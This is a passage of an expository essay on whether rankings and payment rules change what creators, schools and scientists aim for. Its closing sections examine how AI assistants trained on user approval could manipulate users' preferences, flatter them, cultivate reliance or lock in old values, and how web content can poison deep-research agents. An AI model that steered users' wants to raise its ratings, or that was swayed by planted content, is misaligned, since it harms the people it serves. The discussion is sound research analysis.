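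The estimate depends on the assumption that earlier video length affected topics only through the switch to longer videos. Kerkhof's simple comparison of the two groups showed no effect. However, two other findings support the estimate. Earlier length had no clear relationship with changes in topic before November 2015 but a growing one afterwards, and the effect came from channels with at least 1,000 subscribers, which had the most to gain from extra advertisements. The estimate applies to creators who lengthened their videos because they were already close to ten minutes, and may not hold for those who would have done so anyway.

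Kerkhof argues that advertising pushed creators away from popular topics because viewers dislike advertisements and may leave to avoid them. Many critics of commercial media expect the opposite, that advertising makes everyone chase the same audience. Someone annoyed by the third interruption in a phone review can easily find another phone review, but may have nowhere else to go for videos about restoring old tractors. A creator who wants to show more advertisements therefore has a reason to leave crowded topics. Consistent with this, the channels that switched drew their comments from a smaller circle of regulars. The exposure game doesn't include this incentive because its viewers never leave in irritation. Kerkhof also cites a study of a Chinese blogging platform where sharing advertising revenue did lead writers to copy popular topics. The advertisements there were unobtrusive, so readers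 had little reason to go elsewhere.

The channels Kerkhof studied used 44 per cent more distinct keywords in the 15 months after the launch than in the 15 months before it. Videos remained about as concentrated on the most common keywords. Both figures are simple before-and-after comparisons. Creators also choose their own keywords, so some may have changed their labels more than their videos. Still, the evidence suggests that this payment rule increased variety by giving individual creators a reason to stop copying the most popular material.

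Viewers did not clearly benefit. The share of likes among all likes and dislikes fell by about four percentage points from 91 per cent, although the videos seem to have attracted more views. People may have disliked the advertisements more than the videos. The extra views may not show approval either, because YouTube takes a share of advertising revenue and could have recommended videos with more advertising breaks. If it did, its ranking may have added to the effect of the payment rule.

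Creators on Facebook have adapted to similar rules. Slashdot's *By Manufacturing Viral Videos, Magicians Made a Fortune on Facebook* describes a group who make their clips exactly as long as Facebook requires to show an ad.

Data on keywords and video lengths cannot show why creators made these changes. One creator may have left the mainstream to earn more money, which is also a reason to copy it. Another may have used the extra income to make videos about a subject they had always preferred. Kerkhof raises the opposite possibility, that people gave up subjects they cared about and their work suffered as a result.

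### What more attention does

Many people post without being paid, so attention may be a reward in itself. Platforms can test this by showing some creators' work to a larger audience and watching what those creators do next.

*How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?* (Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak, 2026) describes an experiment that Twitter ran with 4.9 million users in September 2021. Twitter chose a third of the users at random and, for two weeks, multiplied their posts' ranking scores by 16. These users didn't know about the boost, but could see any extra likes, replies and reposts. Over the following two weeks, they spent an average of six minutes more on Twitter than the others did, or about 1 per cent more.

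Most of the extra attention went to a small number of accounts. Boosted users received an average of 724 responses during the experiment, compared with 269 for the others, but the median was eight in both groups. This uneven distribution makes it hard to say how much one extra like matters. Dividing the extra minutes by the extra responses gives less than a second of additional use per response. A statistical model that allowed for differences between users gave an average of 8.4 seconds.

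On either estimate, most users barely responded. In the model, the most responsive 1 per cent each spent more than two extra minutes on Twitter for every additional response they received. They tended to have older accounts and more followers than other users, but to visit less regularly. Mummalaneni and colleagues also found that attention led people to write more posts, but did not examine whether the subject or style of the posts changed. Twitter could not have produced the same effect by boosting everyone, because multiplying every score by 16 leaves the order unchanged.

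Creators also responded modestly, on average, to extra exposure in a trial on a large Asian short-video platform. Hu, Huang and Zhang, in *Viewer Traffic Allocation for Small Creator Development*, studied creators with fewer than 1,000 followers, who made up about 99 per cent of the platform's creators. For two weeks in spring 2022, the platform ranked videos by a randomly chosen group of these creators higher. The group received more than three and a half times as much exposure as the others and made 5.87 per cent more videos. Those who were already relatively popular responded more. The platform shares revenue with creators, so some may have been responding to the prospect of money.

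Money is a less likely explanation on Reddit, a discussion site that pays nothing and where most people use invented names. *Paying Attention* (Srinivasan, 2023) examined what people did after one of their posts went viral for the first time. A post counted as viral if it got at least 21 upvotes, Reddit's version of likes, which was enough to put it in the top fifth. Over the next month, people posted 183 per cent more, going from roughly one post a month to three. Posts with more than 500 upvotes had about the same effect as those with just over 20. A smaller sample from TikTok showed a rise of 190 per cent, though successful TikTok creators can earn money.

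These increases are much larger than those in the randomised trials, but the evidence is weaker. Someone may go viral because they have just become more interested in the site, which would also make them post more. Srinivasan argues that a steady improvement in skill would not produce a sudden jump in posting that then faded, as happened here. A temporary burst of enthusiasm could more easily produce that pattern, and posting did rise slightly in the two days before the viral post.

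Srinivasan also ran an experiment in which bots added AI-written comments to randomly chosen Reddit posts. People who received three comments posted 15 per cent more over the next week. Six comments had no effect on average, perhaps because other users were more likely to vote those comments down or accuse the commenters of being bots. People seemed to care about the quality of the attention as well as the amount.

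The Reddit results come close to showing one sign of internalisation, pursuing a score that brings no reward. But posting takes little effort, and nobody showed that these users gave up anything they valued to post more. People also enjoyed being noticed long before upvotes existed, so Reddit may have satisfied a desire they already had.

### Making videos you would not watch

Interviews and observation give a better view of what creators want. The sociologist Ashley Mears studied a "content farm", a company whose members make large numbers of videos designed to go viral. The project described in *Making Cringe Content* (Mears 2023) included 60 interviews and a page where Mears published videos. The creators worked mainly on Facebook, though many also had channels on YouTube and other sites. Most had been entertainers, including singers and many magicians.

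Their videos showed cooking tricks, pranks and staged arguments, often filmed to look as though a bystander had caught them on a phone. They planned the first three seconds with particular care, to stop people scrolling past. They also shared tips about what had worked over the past few days and dropped a style as soon as it stopped working. In mid-2021, the median page at the company earned $30,000 a month.

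Many of these creators looked down on their own videos. Some said they would never watch them, and others joked about the people who did. One live streamer quoted by Mears called the material "So cringe!" Creators who spoke this way still had their own standards and knew their videos fell short of them. They resemble the Chilean journalists who disliked covering popular stories they did not consider news, though the creators seemed less troubled.

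Other cases look more like a change of aim. One woman had built a career as an online personality and joined the company hoping to become better known. She found that viral videos did little for her reputation but paid extremely well, and she eventually removed the links between her name and her page. When a national television programme wanted to show one of her videos, she said she would once have loved the opportunity, but she and her partner decided they would make more money by keeping the rights. The company's founder encouraged such changes, telling creators to think of a large monthly income as their new brand.

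This resembles what Nguyen calls wholesale capture, a change in the values a person professes. But the woman had also learned something new about her options. A performer who has never been offered a large income has never had to choose between money and fame, so her choice may show what she had always wanted. She also said she could be creative and have fun while earning well, which suggests she had not entirely given up her earlier values.

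Application capture would look more like what happened to a vegan creator who used to make videos about vegan living. She became one of the company's most successful members by making dramatic sketches, including one with more than 800 million views. Asked whether she might return to vegan subjects, she said that she still wanted to inspire people and that nothing was stopping her, but that such videos would not reach as many viewers. She professed the same value as before, but reach determined what she made. Her earnings also depended on reach, so the case doesn't show whether she cared about the reach itself or the money.

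A later study, *Learning to Like the Likes and the Hate* (Mears and Beauvais, 2026), comes closer to showing that people can learn to enjoy the numbers themselves. Mears and Beauvais argue that going viral can be disturbing because it exposes creators to huge, unknown and often hateful audiences, but that high-performing creators learn to find it pleasurable. They compare this process to learning to get high on drugs. Platforms deliver metrics in ways that encourage the feeling, and creators teach one another how to interpret them. Even abuse can become enjoyable when it signals that a video is spreading.

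If this account is right, these creators have changed more than their tactics, because they now want something they did not want, or did not know how to enjoy, when they started. This does not show that the pleasure governs their decisions, because nearly all studies of successful creators look at people who earn more when their views rise. A better test would be whether they still chase views on a page that earns nothing.

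PsyPost's *New study sheds light on the psychological burden* reports that most of the creators in one study went through a stage of feeling oppressively dependent on their audience's reactions. They came to rely on metrics as their main source of validation, and some described intense despair when a post failed. People in this state judge themselves by the ranking, much as some of Gawker's editors did, though they may still dislike what it rewards.

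Burnout is harder to interpret because it can result from overwork alone. *Creator burnout is real* (2026) notes that prominent creators have spoken publicly about the risks of platform-dependent work. If creators burn out from making videos they dislike, that suggests they still have their own goals, because someone who had fully adopted the platform's standard would feel no such conflict.

### New aims or new people?

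Kerkhof compared each channel with its own past, using only channels that had published videos both before and after November 2015, so new creators replacing old ones cannot explain the results. Most channels belong to one person or a small group, so many of the same people must have changed what they made. The former musicians and magicians at the content farm also changed their work, some after years of doing something else.

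New channels probably also affected how varied YouTube's videos were. Among all German channels, including those started after the new tool appeared, the number of different keywords rose by 92 per cent, about twice the increase among the channels Kerkhof followed. But videos also became slightly more concentrated on common keywords. Kerkhof suggests that many newcomers may have copied the most popular channels, which would have made the site more uniform even as established creators moved away from the mainstream.

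Payment rules also affect who can afford to continue. In 2017, YouTube began automatically removing ads from videos on sensitive subjects, and many creators reported losing more than half their income. The following year, it stopped sharing ad revenue with channels that had fewer than 1,000 subscribers. Either rule could have changed who made videos by leading some creators to quit, even if those who stayed kept the same goals.

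A platform could change in the same way because people respond differently to attention. Suppose that 100 people each post one video a week, and ten of them double their output whenever their audience grows. If the platform shows everyone's work to more people, those ten will make 20 of the 110 weekly videos, or 18 per cent instead of 10. Viewers would see more from people who love attention, even though nobody loved it more than before. The effect would grow if newcomers copied the creators they saw most often, as with hasty laboratories in science.

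The evidence that existing creators changed their work is therefore strong, at least for the ten-minute rule, but the evidence that they changed their aims comes from a few people describing their own careers, often after becoming rich from them. The content farm's members had chosen to join and had stayed long enough to succeed. One was a folk musician who had put everything into a record that won praise and earned nothing. He then made $30,000 from a video of a staged argument in a car park, which took less than an hour to film. He found this hard to accept, but he kept making the videos. Interviews with the farm's members would miss any musicians who tried the same work and went back to writing songs.

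## Do the old goals return when the ranking is removed or refused?

The creators in these studies were still earning money from views when researchers met them, so nobody could see what they would have created without that income. Institutions provide better evidence, because ranking companies, governments and platforms have sometimes reduced or withdrawn a reward. If an older practice then returns, people had probably been adapting strategically, but a newer practice could persist for at least three reasons.

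If a practice continues after the ranking is removed or refused, people's values may have changed. We would then expect them to keep the practice even when it puts them at a disadvantage, and to teach it to newcomers. The institution may instead have committed money and staff to it. A newspaper with five search specialists on permanent contracts will go on optimising headlines for a while, but we would expect the habit to fade as they leave. Or another metric may have replaced the old one, in which case we would expect the practice to shift towards what the new one rewards.

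### Jobs that law schools stopped funding

The clearest test at American law schools came several years before any of them boycotted *U.S. News*. When jobs were scarce, many schools funded full-time legal jobs for their own graduates, and the magazine counted these like any other job. In 2015, the magazine announced that it would give school-funded jobs less credit.

Law schools funded 833 long-term jobs requiring a law licence for the class of 2014, according to Above the Law's *Law Schools and the Cynicism of Disappearing Jobs* (2016), and 397 for the class of 2015. The number fell from 78 to 6 at George Washington University, from 52 to none at Emory, and from 19 to none at William & Mary. ABA Journal's *Yale remains No. 1 in US News law school rankings* named William & Mary as one of the schools hurt by the new rule.

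Some of the jobs may only have changed category. Jerry Organ, a law professor who tracks graduate employment, pointed out that short-term jobs funded by schools rose from 184 to 277 in the same year. Even if all 93 extra jobs were old ones that had been reclassified, about 340 others had disappeared. A better job market could also have reduced the need for school-funded jobs, though it would hardly have emptied Emory's programme in a year.

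Schools could stop funding the jobs from one class to the next, so sunk investment gave them little reason to continue. The 25 schools that had each funded ten or more jobs cut their combined total from 676 to 295. However, Georgetown kept 35 of its 64 jobs, and some other schools barely cut back. They may have valued the help that the jobs gave their graduates, or the partial credit that remained. Still, few people would ever have seen paying its own graduates as a mark of a good school. Admissions officers are more likely to have internalised the median test score as a standard, because they had judged classes by it for decades.

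The magazine has since restored full credit for these jobs, so their number should rise again if schools had funded them mainly for the ranking. Cornell went from one such job in 2024 to six in 2025, according to The Law Reporters' *Cornell, Duke and NYU Lead 2025 US Law School Hiring Rankings*, but six jobs at one school are weak evidence about the rest. A national count for the classes since 2023 would be more informative.

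### A boycott that left the ranking in place

In November 2022, Yale and Harvard announced that their law schools would no longer participate in the *U.S. News* ranking, which meant only that they would not fill in the magazine's statistical survey (Muller, *Law School Rankings and Federal Policies Regarding Disclosure About Affordability*, 2023). Nearly a third of law schools eventually withheld their internal data (Reuters, *US News law school rankings are out with fewer big moves*, 2024). *U.S. News* kept ranking them all, using public records and its own reputation surveys, so a school that had joined the boycott could still lose applicants or donors if it fell ten places.

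Yale's dean, Heather Gerken, said the formula made schools that encouraged public service look as if their graduates had poor jobs and high debts. After more than 30 years of rankings, she was still defending a goal that the formula penalised. Other observers saw the boycott as a negotiating tactic. An admissions consultant told The Harvard Crimson that the schools had been able to "collectively bargain" over the formula. Above the Law's *Law School Rankings ‘Boycott’ Seems Like… Not So Much A Boycott* (2022) reported that Muller, who votes in the reputation survey, received promotional material from schools that had already announced their withdrawal.

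The boycott doesn't show which account is right, because both motives would have led schools to ask for the same changes. Yale, for example, gained from the decision to restore full credit for school-funded jobs. About 12 per cent of its graduates held such jobs, a far higher share than at the nine other schools projected to lead on employment in Excess of Democracy's *Perhaps the most valuable legal education job in the new USNWR rankings* (2023). Many of these jobs may also have been in the public service that Gerken wanted to protect.

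Yale also had the money to take the risk. Its law school's share of the university endowment provides about $106,000 per student each year, according to *The dollars and math behind Yale Law's withdrawal from USN rankings* (Henderson, 2022). So a poorer school that stayed in the ranking may not have cared about it more than Yale did.

Schools kept watching the ranking even as applicants lost interest in it. Frye and Ryan argue that *U.S. News* kept schools anxious by letting their ranks move more. Schools also still have to answer to trustees and alumni, which could explain their attention even if they haven't internalised the ranking.

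Schools have also built routines around the ranking. Scott's *Boycotting the U.S. News Rankings is Not Enough* describes how deans prepare for its release by meeting with the heads of marketing, fundraising and alumni relations, and sometimes a crisis specialist, to draft messages for every audience. These meetings could continue even after everyone stops believing that the ranking matters.

### Admissions under the new formula

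The boycott led *U.S. News* to change what it rewarded. TaxProf Blog's *Methodology Changes in the New 2024 U.S. News Law School Rankings* (2023) lists the weights before and after.

| Measure | Before | From 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Employment ten months after graduation | 14% | 33% |
| Bar exam results | 3% | 25% |
| Opinions of academics, lawyers and judges | 40% | 25% |
| Median LSAT score of new students | 11.25% | 5% |
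| Spending per student | 9% | None |

Bar results used to count for much less in the ranking than the median LSAT score, and now count for five times as much as that score. An admissions office that pursued a high median only for the ranking now has good reason to stop.

Muller's blog, Excess of Democracy, describes how to tell from LSAT scores whether a law school is pursuing a target median. Such a school spends scholarship money on applicants who just reach the target, then fills many remaining places with people well below it, often those with high grades. Its 75th percentile is therefore only slightly above its median, while its 25th percentile is far below. At the University of Georgia, the three scores were 169, 168 and 156, according to the blog's *Which law schools are most aggressively pursuing admissions UGPA and LSAT medians?* (2023).

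At least one school seems to have carried on. Washington University in St. Louis had a median of 172 and a 25th percentile of 164 in those figures. For students who entered in 2024, its median was 173 and its 25th percentile 163, according to Excess of Democracy's *Inside the USNWR law school rankings* (2024). Most schools' medians did not fall. In Spivey Consulting's *New Law School Admissions Data from the 2024 ABA-Required 509 Disclosures* (2024), the median LSAT score was unchanged at 103 of 196 schools, higher at 60 and lower at 33.

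A later analysis by Muller, reported in TaxProf Blog's *Impact of the Law School Applicant Surge on Discount Rates, Class Sizes* (2026), found instead that the median at most schools rose by only one or two percentile points in a year, while scores at the 25th percentile generally rose faster. The ranking does not count the 25th percentile, so schools may have begun to care more about the whole class. However, a surge of applicants had made it easier to fill every seat with a strong candidate, and scores near the bottom of a class have more room to rise.

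Even without the surge, stronger students at the bottom of the class would help a school's bar results and employment figures, which now make up most of its score. The change could therefore be a response to the new formula rather than a return to an older ideal. To tell these apart, a researcher needs to look at something schools once valued that the new formula still ignores. Need-based scholarships would be a good choice, but Muller notes that public disclosures do not separate them from scholarships for high scores. Average awards rose, though apparently no faster than inflation.

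Spending is harder still to assess. Schools used to report their spending per student privately to *U.S. News*, which stopped using the figure once many refused to supply it. The change removed both a reason to spend money and the main figures that would have shown whether schools cut back.

The new formula gave schools a reason to invest in their careers offices instead. Muller suggested that careers staff might now have the most valuable job in legal education, but did not know whether schools were hiring more of them. In the class of 2025, 83.7 per cent of graduates had long-term, full-time jobs requiring a law licence, the highest share on record. Organ thinks the most likely cause is that older lawyers are retiring (*Continuing Strong Employment Outcomes for the Class of 2025*), so the high share is poor evidence that the ranking changed what schools did.

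### China's instructions on citation indexes

China tried to remove a metric by government order. Its universities had long based promotion, funding and even doctorates on papers in journals listed in the Science Citation Index (SCI). *China's Research Evaluation Reform* (Shu, Liu and Larivière, 2022) reports that some universities paid up to a million yuan, about $150,000, for a single paper. Early in 2020, Chinese scientists angered the public by publishing findings about the new coronavirus in international journals before telling local health workers.

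In February 2020, two Chinese ministries told universities to stop using SCI papers as a direct basis for promotion, according to Xinhua's *China moves to change paper-reliant academic evaluation system in universities* (2020). They also banned cash rewards for individual papers and told researchers to publish at least a third of their papers in Chinese journals.

Chinese researchers published 590,649 indexed papers in 2020, more than in any earlier year. This is weak evidence of their goals, because they would have begun much of that work under the old rules. Shu and colleagues followed the reform for only about 18 months. *The Securitization of Science* (2026) covers a longer period using a different database, and reports that China's annual output rose from about 604,000 papers in 2018 to 1.31 million in 2025.

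Much of the reward for writing papers survived, so output would not necessarily have stalled even if scientists had written only for the reward. Some universities replaced cash for each SCI paper with points that staff could convert into salary at the end of the year. The ministries had left provinces to design new evaluation systems. Sixteen of the 31 issued their own documents, none of which offered an alternative to the index, and the rest forwarded the ministries' instructions. A national programme that gives selected universities extra money also kept using citation indicators.

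Another reason to keep the index was that many Chinese scholars considered it fairer than peer review, which they thought favoured senior people and personal connections. An institution can keep using a metric because its members trust the alternative even less.

The quality of Chinese research does not show what scientists wanted either. *The Securitization of Science* reports that citations to papers written entirely within China, adjusted for field and year, rose from 15 per cent below the world average in 2018 to about the average by 2025. The papers may have improved, but as a country publishes more, its papers also receive more citations from each other, as may have happened in Italy. Persistent misconduct also does not prove that values changed. In a survey published in 2024, 53.7 per cent of trainee doctors at 17 hospitals in south-west China admitted to some form of research misconduct,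 according to *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies*. Without a similar survey from before 2020, nobody can tell whether the ban on cash changed anything.

According to *A study on the content of integrity policies and research integrity management*, many scholars took the instructions to mean that papers should not count at all, and some universities suspended performance awards for the year. A better test could compare the later work of researchers at those universities with that of researchers whose universities had switched to points. If both groups kept choosing the same journals and topics, habit or changed values would explain their choices better than pay would.

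### Universities that gave up a metric

Some universities have renounced a metric without a government telling them to. The 2012 San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA) asks institutions not to use journal impact factors when they hire, promote or fund people. The Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment (CoARA), a mostly European body formed in 2022, asks its members to assess researchers mainly by qualitative judgement and without using university rankings. Utrecht University announced in 2021 that it would drop the impact factor from hiring and promotion. In 2023, it stopped supplying data to *Times Higher Education*'s world ranking, and the University of Zurich did the same in 2024.

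A signature is weak evidence of compliance, because a university can sign and leave its hiring committees to work as before. Even a committee that never mentions impact factors still knows which journals are prestigious. To test whether that knowledge affects hiring, researchers could hide journal titles from half of a committee's members and see whether the two halves prefer different candidates.

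Even full compliance would not remove the incentive for individual researchers to aim for journals with high impact factors. A postdoc in Utrecht who expects to apply for jobs in Munich or Boston still needs papers that will impress committees there, so continuing to aim for those journals may be a sensible response to the job market elsewhere.

Most universities have stayed in the world rankings despite decades of criticism. Gadd argues that they have to advertise their rank to attract students, which makes the rankings look more legitimate. A working group on research evaluation published principles for fair rankings and found that the best-known rankings fell furthest short of them. The three dominant rankers had not responded when Gadd was writing. The universities that leave are probably those that can most easily manage without a rank or that valued it least, so their experience may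 not apply to those that stay.

### Facebook's retreat from news

Facebook's ranking brought newspapers much less engagement between 2021 and 2024, though they had not chosen to leave it. Talaga and colleagues found that reactions to the American news posts they tracked fell by about 78 per cent, while reactions to 21 pages run by shops, sports leagues and other non-news organisations rose. Yet the news organisations posted about as often as before, or slightly more.

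Changed values are not the most likely explanation for why the organisations kept posting with little reward. Sharing a link takes almost no effort once a newsroom has the staff and software to do it. Among the organisations with available data, websites also kept roughly the same number of visitors, so there was little pressure to rethink their work. The study also counted posts without examining what they said. The partial return to print wording in July 2022 shows that newspapers could change their headlines while posting just as often.

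In January 2025, Facebook's parent company, Meta, announced that it would stop demoting news and political content. Average reactions per post rose from 633 to 1,193 around that time, but only outlets of low and medium quality gained. The data end on 13 February, too soon to show whether publishers changed their work in response. Extending Shen's comparison of print and online headlines beyond 2024 could show whether they did. If newspapers had dropped Facebook's style only because it had stopped bringing them readers, the gap between the two headlines should have widened again, most of all at outlets whose reach recovered.

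Canada is a more severe test because Meta blocked all news there in August 2023, after a new law required large platforms to pay publishers. Talaga and colleagues cite research showing that visits to news websites fell. That drop does not show whether editors went back to the stories they would have chosen before Facebook or began making videos to suit TikTok's ranking instead. Researchers would have to track the same outlets' stories and staffing from before the block onward, and count closures separately. If the outlets most dependent on Facebook closed, Canadian news could look more like it did before social media even though no surviving editor had changed anything.

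## Why might AI assistants change what people aim for?

Google now answers some searches with an AI-written summary, so newspapers may next have to tailor their articles to AI systems. People have reason to adapt to an AI system that reads or judges their work, just as they adapted to search engines. AI assistants could also affect people's goals more directly, because people consult them while deciding what to do.

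### Writing for AI readers

A generative search engine turns a question into search queries, collects pages and writes an answer that cites some of them. Few people then visit the pages. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) cites an analysis of 68,879 Google searches, in which 1 per cent of people who saw an AI summary clicked on a source it cited, while 15 per cent of those who saw no summary clicked on an ordinary result. The comparison may overstate the loss, because it leaves out people who saw a summary and then clicked on an ordinary result. Google may also show summaries mainly for questions that a short answer can settle.

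Generative engine optimisation means rewriting a page so that AI-written answers make more use of it. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) describes research which found that authoritative language, quotations, statistics and references can all affect whether a page appears in an answer. The Courier, the invented newspaper from earlier, might replace "Parking charges will probably go up in spring" with "Parking charges will rise by 12 per cent on 1 April, according to the council's budget". If the budget confirms the figure, human readers benefit too. But the Courier has just as strong an incentive to sound certain when its reporter is unsure.

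Researchers commonly score a page's visibility by how much of an AI-generated answer draws on it and how early that material appears. This score is another proxy, since a page can take up more of an answer without improving it. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025) therefore measures the answers' relevance and faithfulness separately from visibility.

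Many of these experiments give the engine a fixed set of pages and test which ones it uses. In real use, the engine first has to find a page, and *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) reports that this step does not follow ordinary search rankings. Earlier studies it reviews found that Google Search, Google's AI summaries and its Gemini assistant draw on substantially different sources, and that a page's visibility varies when someone repeats a query. An editor who checks a single answer will learn very little, and may come to see AI citations as "random", as some journalists saw Google.

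Getting others to mention a page may also matter more than rewriting it. Audits have found that the engines cite independent media much more often than companies' own pages. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* describes a study in which about 30 per cent of citations for political questions went to user-generated content. A company that wants chatbots to recommend its kettle might do better to court reviewers or post on forums than to edit its own site.

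Trade reports suggest that companies already do these things. But the research mostly measures what AI systems cite, so it cannot show how much writers have changed their work, let alone whether they now think a page is good because a chatbot cited it.

A larger change could follow if AI systems became a substantial part of the audience for human work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) suggests that human creators might then cater mainly to AIs, as they already cater to the quirks of recommendation algorithms. Ideas that AI systems can easily understand and pass on would also spread further, which could change a culture even if every writer kept the same goals.

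AI judges could have a similar effect on people who never publish anything. Suppose a hospital uses AI to screen job applications, and an applicant believes it favours measurable achievements. She leaves out the two years she spent caring for her brother and describes a spreadsheet she built. Like the YouTube creators who shortened their videos by mistake, she is acting on a belief about the system that may be wrong. If she still thinks those two years taught her more about nursing, only her tactics have changed. If she comes to see them as wasted time, she has adopted as her own a standard the system may not use.

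### When users score the adviser

In a common training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare an AI assistant's replies, and the developer trains the assistant to produce more of the kind they prefer. The assistant's ratings therefore depend partly on what people want. They can rise because the assistant serves people better, or because people come to want things that are easier to provide.

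Carroll, Foote and colleagues point out in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) that standard training methods treat a person's preferences as fixed. In one of their examples, Alice asks an assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. If the developer trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, it could score higher by soothing her worries about her health than by continually encouraging her to eat well. Alice would then eat badly and feel satisfied, an outcome that might have horrified her when she first asked for help.

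A short calculation shows where the incentive comes from. Suppose a student wants a finished answer in 60 per cent of her requests and an explanation that would let her solve the problem herself in the other 40 per cent. The assistant's finished answers satisfy her 90 per cent of the time, but its explanations only 50 per cent. Her average approval is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74.

Over a year, she loses interest in explanations, until finished answers make up 90 per cent of what she wants. Her average approval rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86, although the assistant is no better at either task. The developer could have achieved the same rise by improving the explanations until she approved of 80 per cent of them, because 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.8 is also 0.86. Average approval therefore can't be used to tell whether the assistant has improved or the student has stopped wanting to learn.

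An AI assistant could change what people aim for even if neither it nor its developer plans to, because training strengthens whatever behaviour raises the score. Suppose that giving a student full answers when she asks for hints makes her less interested in hints, and she then approves of the full answers more. If training counts that higher approval, the assistant will give her full answers more often.

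If the assistant's behaviour caused the change, it is an induced preference shift. The rise in approval doesn't show that the assistant was the cause, because the student might have lost interest in explanations anyway as her exams approached. Across many users, average approval can also rise through selection, as some users leave and others stay. Suppose 60 people want only finished answers and 40 want only explanations, which again gives an average of 0.74. If 33 of the 40 stop using the assistant, average approval among the remaining users is about 0.86, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

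### How far ahead training looks

Whether training rewards changing a user depends partly on its horizon, which is how far into the future it counts the results of a reply. Suppose that steering the student towards finished answers annoys her at first, lowering her approval from 0.74 to 0.64 for ten sessions. After that, she wants mostly finished answers, and her approval stays at 0.86. Compared with leaving her alone, the assistant loses a total of 1.0 in approval over the first ten sessions and gains 0.12 in each later one, so it takes nine more sessions to come out ahead. Training would therefore favour steering her only if it added up approval over at least 19 sessions.

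Carroll and colleagues use the more extreme case of Bob, to whom an AI system can show conspiracy theories. Bob hates the first one, which scores −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each later one at +100. Over three or more steps, influencing him gives a higher total score than leaving him alone. They also prove a more general result for simple cases where a person can change only once and can't change back. If the changed person can be kept more satisfied on average than the original, training for satisfaction at each moment will reward the change, provided the time horizon is long enough.

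Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, finds a similarly sharp threshold in a model of an adviser that can give up a little approval now to make someone rely on it more later. With one set of parameter values, the adviser that maximises approval just answers questions if a session lasts 15 rounds, but cultivates reliance if it lasts 16. The model covers how often people follow advice. The paper leaves changes in what people want to future work. For example, a driver who can no longer find the way without directions may still want to go to the same places.

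A short horizon removes the incentive for slow campaigns of this kind, but it can encourage other forms of influence. Clickbait attracts clicks immediately but loses trust later, so a system that counts only immediate clicks will favour it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. Flattery can also work within a single reply. When annotators compare finished replies, training may reward an assistant for flattering them, sounding authoritative or hiding information. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this may explain sycophancy, the tendency of assistants to tell people what they want to hear.

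It can also be hard to tell how long the horizon is. A developer might train two versions of an assistant on single replies, then release the one that users rate higher after three months. The training would have a short horizon, but the choice between versions would still favour an assistant that had slowly changed its users in ways that raised its ratings.

### Objectives beyond approval

Developers can weaken the incentive by rewarding something that does not depend on the user's current wishes. Suppose half of the assistant's score comes from the student's approval and half from a test of what she has learned. The 0.12 rise in approval now adds only 0.06 to the score, and a fall of 0.12 in her test result would cancel it. However, the assistant might then teach her only what the test measures.

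Developers also give assistants written principles, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. These can include considering a person's long-term interests, but *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) argues that vague principles fail in new situations and need constant patching.

A harder problem is deciding which of a person's changing wishes an assistant should serve. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find flaws in all of them. Some of the objectives use a baseline, which is how the person's preferences would have changed without the AI.

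| What the AI tries to satisfy | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person's wishes at each moment | Can reward making those wishes easier to satisfy |
| The wishes the person ends up with | Ignores objections the person had along the way |
| The wishes the person started with | Can hold people to views they would have outgrown |
| The wishes on the baseline path | Gives up on helping people improve on that path |
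| Wishes at each moment, without changing the baseline path | May leave the AI able to do little or nothing |
| Only the immediate response | Can still reward clickbait, and limits what the AI can do |
| One set of wishes chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it |
| Every set of wishes the person might come to have | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

An assistant can change a person even by serving their original wishes, though this sounds like the safest approach. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition encourages him to become one. He does and hates it, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because it is still serving his original wish.

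The last objective in the table allows influence only when every version of the person would be at least as well off as without the AI. In Bob's case, it permits only leaving him alone, because Bob as he is now and Bob the conspiracy theorist want opposite things. Carroll and colleagues do not conclude that assistance is impossible, since people often help each other acceptably without a theory of whose preferences should count. Their deliberately simple examples show what training could reward, but not how often real assistants change people.

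### Holding people to their old goals

An assistant could also prevent changes that a person would have welcomed. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) calls this value lock-in. In the paper's model, an assistant keeps a profile of its user's values. Using the assistant pulls the user back towards that profile, while experience pulls them towards values that suit their current circumstances.

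In a simplified version of this model, a new parent's values lie on a scale from 0, for putting career first, to 1, for putting family first. The parent starts at 0. Their new circumstances pull them towards 1, while the assistant pulls them towards its profile of them, which also starts at 0. If the two pulls are equally strong and the assistant never updates its profile, the parent settles at 0.5. If it does update the profile, the parent eventually reaches 1, though more slowly than without the assistant.

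The full model adds social influence, random exploration and sudden changes in society. It also allows for a "trust trap", in which people keep relying on an assistant because it agrees with them, even though both have failed to keep up with changes in the people's circumstances. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that assistants should adapt as people's values change. But they assume that assistants pull people towards their past values, and their simulations include no human data. An assistant that adapts quickly will also adapt to changes it caused, so faster updating doesn't solve the problem Carroll and colleagues describe.

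### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues raise a similar concern about whole societies. They argue that economies, cultures and governments serve human interests partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. Ideas spread through people, and those that badly harm their followers tend to die out along with the communities that hold them. If AI takes over most of these roles, these systems could keep running with much less pressure to serve human interests.

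States that live on oil revenue depend less on taxing their citizens, so they have less need to give citizens a say. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies might be in the same position. Kulveit and colleagues also argue that the changes would reinforce each other. A company that profits from replacing workers could spend some of the money on lobbying and on persuading the public that the change is good. This could all happen without AI systems seeking power, because companies and governments that refused to hand work over to AI would lose to competitors that handed it over.

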